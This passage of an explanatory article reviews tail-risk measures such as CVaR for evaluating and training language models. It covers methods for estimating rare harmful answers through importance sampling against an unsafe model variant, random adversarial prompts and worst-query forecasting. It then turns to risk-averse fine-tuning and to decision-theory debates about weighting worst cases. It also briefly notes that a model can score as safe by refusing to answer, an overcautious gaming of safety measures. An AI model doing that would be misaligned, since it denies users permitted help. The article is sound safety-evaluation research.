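Suppose that half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and that each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original model. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

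Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about this size, and that their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Rare answers also affected comparisons between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when they always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers per query, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries and Qwen to 64%.

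The method requires access to the model's weights, and the AI judge can make mistakes. If the unsafe version almost never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original gives, most estimates will be too low.

An estimate for one query is weak evidence of the risk for similar ones. For Phi-4, rewording one query raised the estimated probability of harm from about one in a million to 0.19. To study risk over many queries, the researchers used 25 rewrites of each of 309 benchmark queries as a stand-in for Q. Estimates from a random 30% of the rewrites predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70% well. But rewrites of the same original query would normally fall on both sides of such a split, so this was an easier test than predicting risk on unrelated queries.

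### Conditioning on ever more severe behaviour

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduced RARETRAP, a method that randomizes the inputs. It generates each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and converting them into 40 tokens (words or word fragments), using the numerical representations of tokens in a second, "surrogate" language model. The resulting distribution of prompts replaces Q. The open-weight models under test always output the most likely next token, so all the randomness in their results came from the prompts. The two commercial models used their normal random sampling.

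One behaviour the researchers measured was giving an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. They tested 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers. They then made small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, rejecting any change that made the answer shorter than the current cut-off. The rule for proposing changes preserves the original probabilities, so the new set approximates a sample from the worst 10% of prompts. Repeating the process gives a sample from the worst 1%, and so on.

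For Nemotron Nano 9B, the cut-offs were 637 and then 1,267 tokens. In the next set, 93% of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.0093. The estimate took 2,800 tests. The average severity in the first intermediate set could also be used to estimate CVaR at α = 0.1, and the average in the second could be used for α = 0.01. However, the researchers stopped answers just above 20,000 tokens, which would understate the severity of the longest ones.

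In four comparisons, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues do not claim to have validated much smaller estimates, such as 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. Ties in severity between answers can also bias the results.

The choice of prompt distribution can matter more than sampling error. For Nemotron Nano, the probability rose from 0.0093 to 0.545 when the researchers built the prompts from that model's own token representations instead of a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues make clear that neither figure estimates how often real users would encounter the problem. Using the same surrogate for every model allows comparisons under one Q, but those prompts are largely artificial, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

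### Extrapolating from the worst observed cases

An evaluator can also try to predict risks beyond the range of the sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested between 100 and 1,000 queries and used the results to estimate the risk of the worst query among tens of thousands. Their method involves randomness in both outputs and inputs. Each query has some probability of producing the behaviour when the model's output is sampled, and the method forecasts the highest of these probabilities among queries drawn from a distribution.

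The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It then fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extends the line to forecast p for rarer queries. Suppose that the top 1% of queries have a p of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% have at least 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in the share then multiplies log p by three quarters, so the forecast minimum is about 0.006 for the top 0.01% and 0.02 for the top 0.001%.

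In tests on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, forecasts of the worst query's probability of producing a harmful answer were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the worst ten. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same information.

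The line depends on only ten observations, and a small sample may not reach the part of the tail where a straight line fits. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, which serves as Q. They suggest building the test set from past usage or a small public trial. That assumption would fail if attackers changed their queries in response to the model or if users found new uses for it.

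## What changes when real models are ranked or trained by tail risk

In the running example, the mean and CVaR rank h1 and h2 differently. Rankings of real models can depend much less on the choice of measure. *SHARP*, published in January 2026, reports the mean and the CVaR at α = 0.05 for eleven language models, and the two measures put 54 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

### Eleven language models and 901 prompts

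The models date from 2024 and 2025. Each gave one answer to each of 901 socially sensitive prompts, which serve as equally weighted contexts. Three language models judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers turned these judgements into four scores between 0 and 1, for bias (b), unfairness (f), ethical problems (e) and unreliable claims (k). They then combined the scores into one harm score, H, and converted it into a log-risk:

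H = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − e)(1 − k)

log-risk = −log(1 − H)

H cannot exceed 1, but the log-risk keeps rising as H approaches 1. It is about 2.3 at H = 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, and a tiny added constant caps it at 13.8. The table lists the models by mean log-risk. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of a model's total log-risk that comes from its worst 5% of prompts.

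| Model | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.05 (95% interval) | Share from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 (1.31–2.00) | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 (3.48–4.27) | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.90 (3.34–4.67) | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 (4.07–4.94) | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.209 | 5.29 (4.95–5.61) | 22% |
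| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 (5.11–6.49) | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 (5.28–6.88) | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 (6.65–9.33) | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 (6.89–10.17) | 19% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro switch order when the eleven models are ranked by CVaR instead of mean risk. Claude has the slightly lower mean, but Gemini has the lower CVaR. The models differ mainly in their overall level of risk, so those with more harm on average also have more in the worst 5%.

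The abstract of *SHARP* describes more than twofold differences in tail risk between models with similar average risk, but the table contains no such pair. Whenever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, their means differ by a factor of at least 2.8. *SHARP* also states that the tail separates the models much more than the mean does. This is true of absolute gaps, since the best and worst models are 6.7 apart on CVaR and 2.0 apart on the mean. But the relative gap is larger on the mean, where the worst model's value is almost fourteen times the best model's, compared with five times on CVaR.

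GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures, and the 95% interval for the difference between their CVaRs includes zero. An appendix nevertheless presents them as an example of a "decision flip" between the measures.

The researchers recommend using CVaR to exclude models above a limit, rather than to rank every model. In these results, only a CVaR limit between 3.50 and 3.78 would admit a set of models that no limit on the mean could select. The choice of tail share, α, also makes little difference. The paper's rank correlations imply that changing α from 5% to 10% reverses the order of one pair of models, as does changing it from 5% to 2.5%. At least 52 of the 55 pairs therefore keep the same order at all four tail shares (2.5%, 5%, 10% and 100%, which is the mean).

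CVaR makes more difference to the comparison between kinds of harm. All eleven models have a higher mean score for unreliable claims than for bias, but nine of them have a higher CVaR for bias. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the means are 0.117 for unreliable claims and 0.100 for bias, while the CVaRs are 0.66 and 0.74. An engineer who looked only at means might work on the wrong problem. However, the two scores are built from different questions with different formulas, so equal scores need not mean equal harm.

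### Resampling, judges and the scale of harm

The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling the 901 prompts 10,000 times, using the same resampled prompts for every model. The interval for the difference in CVaR excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs of models. They do not give the interval for the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose separate intervals overlap on both measures. The one reversal could therefore be due to chance.

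The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, two of which were also being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both measures. Removing GPT-5.1 from the panel leaves the CVaR ranking unchanged, while removing either of the other judges reverses the order of three pairs of models. So the ranking depends more on which models judge than on whether the evaluator uses the mean or CVaR. The researchers did not try a panel that excluded the tested models, or check the judgements against human ones. They also warn that a model can score well by refusing to answer, because their measure does not include usefulness.

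The scale also affects the ranking. Qwen3-235B has a higher CVaR than Gemini 2.5 Pro on log-risk (3.90 against 3.87) but a lower one on H (0.967 against 0.971). The logarithm stretches the top of the scale, so this pattern suggests that Qwen's worst answers vary more and include some extreme ones. Rankings by mean can change too. DeepSeek-Chat has a lower mean log-risk than Mistral Large but a higher mean H (0.434 against 0.413).

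On H, the mean and CVaR rank three pairs of models in opposite orders, instead of one. But ten of the eleven CVaRs on that scale lie between 0.96 and 1, so these reversals come from tiny differences. Even on log-risk, the difference in CVaR between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen is only 0.03, with an interval from −0.89 to 0.65.

### Win rates and the size of a loss

Nitsure and colleagues found a much larger change in rank when they compared twelve language models on 5,000 instructions. They scored each answer on eight automatic metrics, such as its similarity to an expected answer. They then converted each metric to a percentile among all the models' answers and took the geometric mean of the percentiles to get one score per answer, where higher is better.

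Strict stochastic dominance leaves many pairs of models unranked, so they measured how close each model comes to dominating its rivals. For second-order dominance, they compared two models' total scores over the worst share p of answers, for every p. They then calculated what share of the squared gap came from values of p where a model scored lower than its rival, and averaged this over all rivals. For first-order dominance, they did the same with the score at each quantile instead of the total. The table shows where Google's Flan-T5 ranked among the twelve models.

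| Ranking method | One combined score | Separate metrics, rankings merged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 6th | 5th |
| First-order dominance | 11th | 8th |
| Second-order dominance | 12th | 12th |

Leaderboards often use the mean win rate, which according to Nitsure and colleagues "only counts wins". In the running example, h1 beats h2 for 98% of patients no matter how high h1's risk is at the clinic. A win rate, like a 95% quantile, can therefore hide a harm that mean risk would reveal.

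This accounts for some of Flan-T5's fall, but it is hard to tell how much. First-order dominance reflects the size of the gaps but has no built-in emphasis on the worst answers. Under it, Flan-T5 already loses five of the six places on the combined score and three of the seven with separate metrics. The split between the two effects is rough because squaring the gaps gives large ones extra influence, and Flan-T5's largest gaps may be among its worst answers.

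Nitsure and colleagues do not publish a ranking by the plain mean, which would help settle the question. They give two formulas for the win rate. One counts the rivals with a lower average score, which for a single combined score gives the same ranking as the mean. The other counts the prompts on which a model matches or beats every rival. Their explanation fits the second formula, but if they used the first, Flan-T5's fall on the combined score would reflect a real difference between ranking by the mean and ranking by the tail.

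In a second experiment, five models completed about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts, ten times each. First- and second-order dominance ranked the models the same way on the combined prompts, but the ranking depended on the type of prompt. When the researchers scored only the generated text, MPT-30B ranked first by second-order dominance on the toxic prompts and fourth on the non-toxic ones. An evaluator could therefore change the ranking by changing the mix of prompts, and so Q, without changing the aggregator.

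### Training on the worst examples

Training can produce the trade-offs that were mostly missing among the eleven language models. *Just Train Twice*, by Liu and colleagues, uses four datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the right label. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A model that relies on the background can do well on average but will misclassify many waterbirds on land, which make up about 1% of the training data.

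They compared ordinary training with training on CVaR over individual examples, and with their own method. Their method trains an ordinary model for a short time, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a new model on data that repeats those examples several times. A fourth method used group labels to directly minimise the worst group's loss. Each cell gives average accuracy, then accuracy for the worst group.

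| Dataset | Ordinary | CVaR | Just Train Twice | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3%, 72.6% | 96.0%, 75.9% | 93.3%, 86.7% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 95.6%, 47.2% | 82.5%, 64.4% | 88.0%, 81.1% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 82.4%, 67.9% | 82.0%, 68.0% | 78.6%, 72.6% | 81.4%, 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 92.6%, 57.4% | 92.5%, 60.5% | 91.1%, 69.3% | 88.9%, 69.9% |

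On all four datasets, ordinary training ranked first by average accuracy and last by worst-group accuracy. Averaged across the datasets, CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.7. Just Train Twice lowered average accuracy only slightly more, by 4.2 points, but raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2. Most of CVaR training's worst-group gain came from CelebA. Its small gain on CivilComments may not be reliable, since Zhai and colleagues measured a slight fall on that dataset.

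Liu and colleagues compared the examples that each method emphasised to find the reason. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 19% of the examples that Just Train Twice repeated. Their share of the CVaR tail varied between 1% and 10% during training, because CVaR selects a new set of worst examples after every update. On CelebA, CVaR performed best with a tail of under 1% of examples, and that tail contained only 13% of the worst group's examples. When the researchers changed Just Train Twice to update its list of errors during training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs (passes through the data) and 77.1% with updates every 10.

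All the methods in the table needed some group labels, because the researchers used worst-group accuracy on a validation set to choose settings such as the length of training. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 64.4% to 36.1% for CVaR and from 81.1% to 40.6% for Just Train Twice. Both methods then did worse than ordinary training, which reached 47.2% when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy. Tail-sensitive training can therefore lose its benefit if the final model is selected by average accuracy.

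### Patient subgroups

The same kind of method did little for hospital patients. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, predicted deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions from three databases of health records, the largest covering 212,140 patients. They divided patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. They compared ordinary training on all patients with four alternatives:

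- a separate model for each subgroup;
- equal numbers of training examples from each subgroup;
- ordinary training, with the final model chosen by its performance for the worst subgroup;
- training that directly minimises the worst subgroup's loss, or improves another measure of its performance.

The alternatives rarely improved on ordinary training, whether overall, for the worst subgroup or for any other subgroup. Ordinary training still left large differences between subgroups. When predicting deaths in hospital, it gave a patient who died a higher score than one who survived 89% of the time among those aged 30 to 45, and 73% of the time among those aged 75 to 90. Choosing the model by the worst subgroup's score on this measure raised the overall figure by less than one percentage point, didn't improve the worst subgroup, and made the predicted probabilities less accurate overall. Equal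 sampling, however, made the predicted probabilities more accurate for Black patients.

Some age-based versions of worst-subgroup training made predictions clearly worse, especially for younger patients. One likely cause is that a subgroup's loss depends on how common death is in it as well as on how good the model is. About 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 45 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 90, and the subgroups' losses mostly followed their death rates. A method that concentrates on the highest loss can therefore concentrate on the oldest patients even if it cannot improve predictions for them. Pfohl and colleagues also tried subtracting an estimate of the loss due to the death rate alone, similar to the calibration constants in Słowik and Bottou. This version did the least damage of the age-based ones.

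The contrast with Waterbirds suggests that tail-sensitive training helps most when the ordinary model relies on a shortcut that fails for a small group. Liu and colleagues chose their datasets because earlier work had found that problem in them. If the ordinary model already performs about as well on each subgroup as the data allow, changing the aggregator will help little. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that further gains may require more data or cleaner records.

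### Fine-tuning on a language model's worst answers

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from people's choices between answers. In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues introduced a risk-averse version, which uses a fixed fraction α for each version of the model. It takes the average reward over the worst α of the possible answers to each prompt, averages these values over prompts, and trains the model to maximise the result.

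In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes α as an input, much as Singh and colleagues did for prediction models. For their main tests, they trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, at tail shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at values in between. The table compares this model with two models trained by the earlier method at fixed tail shares. Higher scores are better throughout.

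| Task | Tail share in test | Trained at α = 0.1 | Trained at α = 0.9 | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Harmless answers | 0.2 | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Harmless answers | 0.8 | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Non-toxic text | 0.2 | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| Non-toxic text | 0.8 | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |

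The comparison doesn't report the plain mean, so the test at α = 0.8 is the closest evidence of whether caution lowers average performance. On the two safety tasks, the model trained at α = 0.1 scored higher than the one trained at 0.9 in both tests, so caution caused no visible reduction in performance. The α = 0.1 model also scored almost as well as the adjustable model, so users have little reason to adjust the setting on those tasks.

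Only the film reviews show a reversal, and those figures do not fit together. The score is a probability and cannot exceed 1. If the model trained at α = 0.9 averages 0.69 over its worst 60% of answers, as the paper reports, its average over the worst 80% can be at most

(0.6 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.77.

The reported value is 0.89. If it were 0.77, it would be below the other model's 0.79 and the reversal would disappear. The scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so noise could explain the discrepancy, but it could also have produced the reversal.

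Training the adjustable model takes less computation than training a separate model for each tail share. It adds about 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time of a single model. Another language model preferred the separately trained models' answers to the adjustable model's in between 49% and 56% of comparisons. Liu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are imperfect substitutes for human judgement and that training may exploit their errors.

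### Risk in preference games

Another approach has two copies of a language model compete, instead of assigning a reward to each answer. Both copies answer the same prompt, and each copy's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its answer. The goal of training is an equilibrium, where neither copy can gain by changing how it answers. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) replaced the average payoff in this game with a risk measure.

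Suppose one answer is certain to beat half of the opponent's possible answers and certain to lose to the rest, while a second answer has an even chance against each of them. Both have an average payoff of 0.5. At α = 0.5, the first has a CVaR of 0 and the second 0.5, so a cautious player prefers the second.

In the ordinary game, the two players' payoffs always add up to 1, which lets a single model train by playing against itself. Their CVaRs need not add up to 1, because each is calculated from that player's own worst outcomes. For example, if each player's payoff is equally likely to be 1 or 0, both have a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5. Horwitz and colleagues prove that self-play still works, because adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the risk measure, so both players face the same problem apart from a constant.

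They also consider where to apply the risk measure. Applying it to the opponent's answers or to different groups of judges changes the equilibrium, while applying it across prompts affects how training proceeds but not the ideal way to answer each prompt. A model that sees the prompt can answer each one differently, so in principle it can improve on rare prompts without getting worse on common ones. When its capacity or training time is limited, it has to trade quality on some prompts for quality on others.

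Horwitz and colleagues report that their method improved win rates on safety and caused no statistically significant fall in the ordinary win rate. The method could still have lowered the ordinary win rate, particularly if the test was small, so this result doesn't establish their claim of robustness without a loss in performance.

Win probabilities also limit what CVaR can detect, because they don't measure how much worse the losing answer is. An answer that every judge finds slightly worse than the opponent's has a payoff of 0, the same as one that every judge finds catastrophic. CVaR over these payoffs penalises answers that are likely to lose to part of the opponent's range, but it cannot distinguish a dangerous answer from a dull one if both always lose.

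### What counted as a context, and whether severity varied

These studies apply the tail to different things, so a "worst 5%" in one does not correspond to a "worst 5%" in another.

| Study | The tail or worst case covers | Measure of severity |
|---|---|---|
| *SHARP* | Prompts, with one answer each | Judges' scores, converted to log-risk |
| Nitsure and colleagues | Answers across all prompts | Percentiles among all models' answers |
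| *Just Train Twice* | Training examples for CVaR, groups in the test | Graded loss in training, right or wrong in the test |
| Pfohl and colleagues | Patient subgroups | Prediction loss or ranking accuracy |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues | Possible answers to one prompt | Reward or cost scores |
| Horwitz and colleagues | The opponent's possible answers | Probability of losing a comparison |

Only the two studies of groups directly measure whether identifiable groups fare badly. In the fine-tuning study, the researchers take the tail within each prompt and then average over prompts, so a model that answers a rare prompt poorly every time can still score well if it does well on the other prompts.

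*Just Train Twice* counted every error equally in its test, so the mean and the tail could differ only because it compared error rates between groups. The percentiles in Nitsure and colleagues do vary between answers, but they understate extreme harm, because an answer a thousand times worse than the next-worst one ranks only one place below it.

*SHARP* found one reversal between the rankings by mean and by CVaR, but its scale allowed many more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a mean log-risk of 0.158. If all of that risk had come from its worst 5% of prompts, its CVaR would have been 0.158 ÷ 0.05, or about 3.2. Llama 3.1 405B has a mean of 2.15, and its CVaR would also have been 2.15 if its risk had been the same on every prompt. Even these two models, which are the furthest apart on the mean, could therefore have changed places under CVaR. They did not because of how they behave on these prompts,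 and a different set of prompts could produce more reversals.

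## Whether a decision-maker should give the worst contexts extra weight

When the mean and CVaR rank two hypotheses differently, the risk profiles don't determine which ranking a decision-maker should follow. Choosing h2 over h1 gives a unit of harm at the clinic more weight than a unit in the city, and that needs a justification. The arguments for averaging are that it follows from the axioms of expected utility, that the severity of a harm should be counted in the loss, and that gains and losses even out over many independent repetitions.

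### The independence axiom

The expected-utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern assumes that a person can rank any two options, that these rankings are transitive, and that they do not jump when probabilities change slightly. Its most disputed assumption is *independence*. If someone prefers one option to another, mixing each with the same third option in the same proportion should not reverse that preference.

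CVaR violates this axiom. Suppose rule f has a risk of 0 or 10 with equal chance, and rule g always has a risk of 6. Then suppose that, with probability one half, a situation occurs in which both rules have a risk of 20 instead.

| Comparison | f | g | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, alone | 5 | 6 | f |
| CVaR at α = 0.9, alone | 5.56 | 6 | f |
| Mean, after mixing | 12.5 | 13 | f |
| CVaR at α = 0.9, after mixing | 13.89 | 13.78 | g |

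CVaR at α = 0.9 drops the best 10% of the weight. After mixing, all of that 10% comes from the half where the rules differ, so that half loses a fifth of its weight. The tail share there is therefore 0.8 instead of 0.9, and at 0.8 the CVaR of f is 6.25, which is worse than 6. More generally, mixing in a worse shared situation with probability m < α changes the tail share for everything else from α to (α − m)/(1 − m).

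No change to the loss scale would make an average behave like this. If v(r) is the disvalue of a risk r, a decision-maker who averages prefers f exactly when v(0) + v(10) is less than 2v(6). The shared situation adds the same amount to both sides, so it cannot affect the choice.

Defenders of the axiom say that an outcome common to both options gives no reason to choose between them. Many people break the axiom, as the economist Maurice Allais argued in 1953 with a pair of choices between lotteries, but a common pattern of choice is not necessarily rational. The more serious objection comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) that a person may reasonably care how an outcome ranks among an option's possible outcomes. The shared situation changes those ranks, so it can matter even though it is the same for both rules.

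### A plan that the evaluator later reverses

With the same numbers, CVaR also creates a problem with planning. Suppose an evaluator chooses a rule in December for the following year, when there is a 50% chance of an epidemic in which both rules would have a risk of 20. In December, CVaR favours g. If the evaluator learns in January that there is no epidemic, CVaR favours f. If there is an epidemic, the rules are equally good. The evaluator therefore planned to use g although nothing they could learn in January would make g the better choice.

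This can lead to avoidable harm. In December the evaluator would accept 0.1 units of extra harm in every situation to secure g, since 13.88 is below 13.89. In January they would accept another 0.4 to switch to f, since 5.96 is below 6. They would end up with f and 0.5 units of extra harm, when they could have chosen f at the start and avoided the extra harm.

An evaluator who foresees the switch will not pay for g, but then the choice no longer follows December's CVaR. The evaluator could instead keep to the plan by using a tail share of 0.8 in January, which favours g, but the January choice would then depend on an epidemic that did not happen. The objection matters less when nobody can change the rule after learning more, as with a medical device that the manufacturer cannot update. Only the conflict with independence then remains.

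### Contextual consistency

In *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information*, Tao, Delage and Xu (2025) study decisions made after the context is observed but before the outcome is known. They compare the risk within each context with an overall risk calculated in advance. The overall measure is *contextually consistent* if a policy that is no riskier than another in any context never has a higher overall risk. It is *strictly* consistent if such a policy also has a strictly lower overall risk whenever it is less risky in contexts with positive probability.

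CVaR over all pooled outcomes fails this test. When the two contexts are an epidemic and no epidemic, f's CVaR is no higher than g's in either context, but g's pooled CVaR is lower than f's. The table shows the results of other combinations for the same example.

| Within each context | Across contexts | f | g | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of all outcomes pooled, α = 0.9 | – | 13.89 | 13.78 | Fails |
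| CVaR, α = 0.9 | CVaR, α = 0.9 | 13.58 | 13.78 | Holds, but not strictly |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | Mean | 12.78 | 13.00 | Holds strictly |
| Entropic, γ = 0.01 | Entropic, γ = 0.01 | 12.84 | 13.24 | Holds strictly |

Applying CVaR twice, first within contexts and then across them, is not strictly consistent because the second step can ignore good contexts. For example, at α = 0.5 the epidemic makes up the whole tail, so f and g both score 20, even though g has a lower CVaR than f when there is no epidemic (6 rather than 10). Averaging across contexts avoids this problem for any coherent risk measure used within them, including the mean plus upper semideviation.

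Tao and colleagues prove that a strictly consistent measure leads to the best decision in almost every context, if the policy is free to respond to the context and some continuity and uniqueness conditions hold. They point out that the best policy then does not depend on how the decision-maker combines risks across contexts, as long as a higher risk in any context always raises the total. In the running example, that policy uses h1 in the city and h2 at the clinic. A decision-maker has to weigh contexts against each other only when one rule must serve several of them.

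Consistency therefore doesn't single out the mean. Entropic risk satisfies it too, and for a large enough γ it ranks h2 above h1.

### Severity as part of the loss

A defender of averaging can answer complaints about catastrophes by correcting the loss scale, but *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2020) shows that the axioms of expected utility theory leave much of that scale undetermined. On one view, people can measure the value of outcomes independently of risk and should maximise its expectation. If each life saved has equal value, this normally means maximising the expected number of lives saved. The axioms support only the weaker view that a decision-maker should maximise the expectation of some increasing function of lives saved. That function can curve in either direction by any amount, so the axioms do not even require someone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51%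 chance of saving ten.

With harm, too, an evaluator who averages the squared risks, and so chooses h2, satisfies every axiom. The theorem therefore implies that a rational ranking is an average on some scale, but not that h1 is better.

Changing the scale gives priority to people who are badly off in absolute terms. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended a view like this, in which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how others are doing. Buchak calls her alternative *relative prioritarianism* because it gives priority to people who are worse off than others. A loss scale can't represent this relative priority, because the harm recorded for one patient would have to change whenever another patient's harm did.

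Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues separate the two concerns differently in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*. They use measures of social welfare from economics as a constraint when training a model. The engineer still minimises the ordinary loss, but only among models that provide enough welfare.

### Many independent repetitions

The argument from repetition uses the law of large numbers. As a series of independent choices gets longer, the probability that maximising the expectation does better than a given alternative approaches one. Suppose each patient's context in the running example is an independent draw from Q.

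| Number of patients | Chance that h1 causes less total harm than h2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 1,000 | about 95% |
| 10,000 | above 99.99% |

Even an evaluator who is averse to tail risk should take this seriously. For the average harm over 10,000 such patients, CVaR at α = 0.05 is about 1.9 for h1 and 2.07 for h2. Someone who cares about the worst totals, rather than the worst contexts, would therefore prefer h1, as would someone who averages over contexts.

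Tarsney reports a general consensus that long-run arguments fail. They assume an infinite series of choices, but people make only finitely many, and it is unclear why the infinite series should matter to someone who will not face it. The argument also needs contexts to be drawn independently. If Q expresses uncertainty about a single context that everyone will share, there is a 2% chance that h1 causes a harm of 40 to all 10,000 patients, and adding patients doesn't reduce that chance. Finally, low total harm does not compensate the patients at the clinic for harm that benefits people elsewhere.

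### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's case for tail aversion starts with how one person evaluates a gamble. In her example, someone with a dull job worth 4 units of utility, a measure of benefit, considers joining a start-up. The start-up would bring a utility of 1 with probability 0.2, 4 with probability 0.5, 6 with probability 0.29 and 7 with probability 0.01.

Her method starts with the gamble's guaranteed minimum and adds each further benefit, multiplied by a weight. In expected utility, the weight is the probability p of getting at least that much. *Risk-weighted expected utility* replaces p with r(p), where the function r describes the person's attitude to risk.

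| Benefit | Probability p | Weight if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 more | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 2 more | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 1 more | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly above the present job's, but its risk-weighted value is only 3.10, so this person keeps the job. Someone who considered only the worst outcome would value the start-up at 1. Buchak argues that the values and probabilities of the outcomes do not determine how to combine them, and that weighting by probability is one of several permissible ways.

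Applied to contexts, r(p) = p² gives the two-draw measure described earlier, which favours h2. CVaR corresponds to r(p) = max(0, p − (1 − α)) ÷ α. At α = 0.05, this function gives no weight to an improvement that reaches only the better-off 90%. Buchak's relative prioritarianism holds that everyone's interests should get some weight, so it gives more support to a mixture of CVaR and the mean than to CVaR alone.

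A decision-maker also has to define "worst". Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares charitable projects and distinguishes aversion to bad states of the world from aversion to making no difference or doing harm. Under the first kind of aversion, projects to prevent a human catastrophe remained at least five times as cost-effective as the next-best option if their effects lasted 10,000 years or more. Even a little of the second kind made the riskier of these projects worse than doing nothing. CVaR expresses the first kind when calculated over context risks and the second when calculated over changes from the current rule.

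### Harsanyi, Rawls and the veil of ignorance

Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. In papers from 1953 and 1955, Harsanyi assumed that each person has an equal chance of being anyone and can compare how well off different people would be. A person who maximises expected utility then chooses the society with the highest average utility.

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) denies that people behind the veil can assign such probabilities. They can tell which group would be worst off, and Rawls argued that they would make its position as good as possible. This principle governs how goods such as income and opportunity are distributed, and it applies only once everyone has adequate basic liberties.

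According to Buchak, Rawls thought that people should choose the option with the best worst case if three conditions hold: they cannot assign probabilities, they care little about gains above the level they can guarantee, and the other options could turn out far worse than that level. The last two conditions plausibly hold for the choice between h1 and h2, but the first fails if the evaluator knows how many patients use the clinic.

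Rawls also thought it was too much to ask the worst-off to accept less so that better-off people could gain even more. Buchak agrees that disappointments among the worse-off need a stronger justification, but thinks the better-off are owed a justification too. The better-off might readily give up 10 units of utility so that others gain 20, but could reasonably object to losing 2,000 so that others gain 10.

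Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances and comparisons of well-being, but replaces expected utility with risk-weighted expected utility. People's attitudes to risk differ, so she adds a principle about choosing for others. Suppose an acquaintance's shoulder hurts, and the cause is equally likely to be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice is safer. Buchak thinks you should choose ice unless you know the person would take the risk. Behind the veil, everyone should therefore adopt the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. The result lies between Harsanyi's average and Rawls's concern for the worst-off alone.

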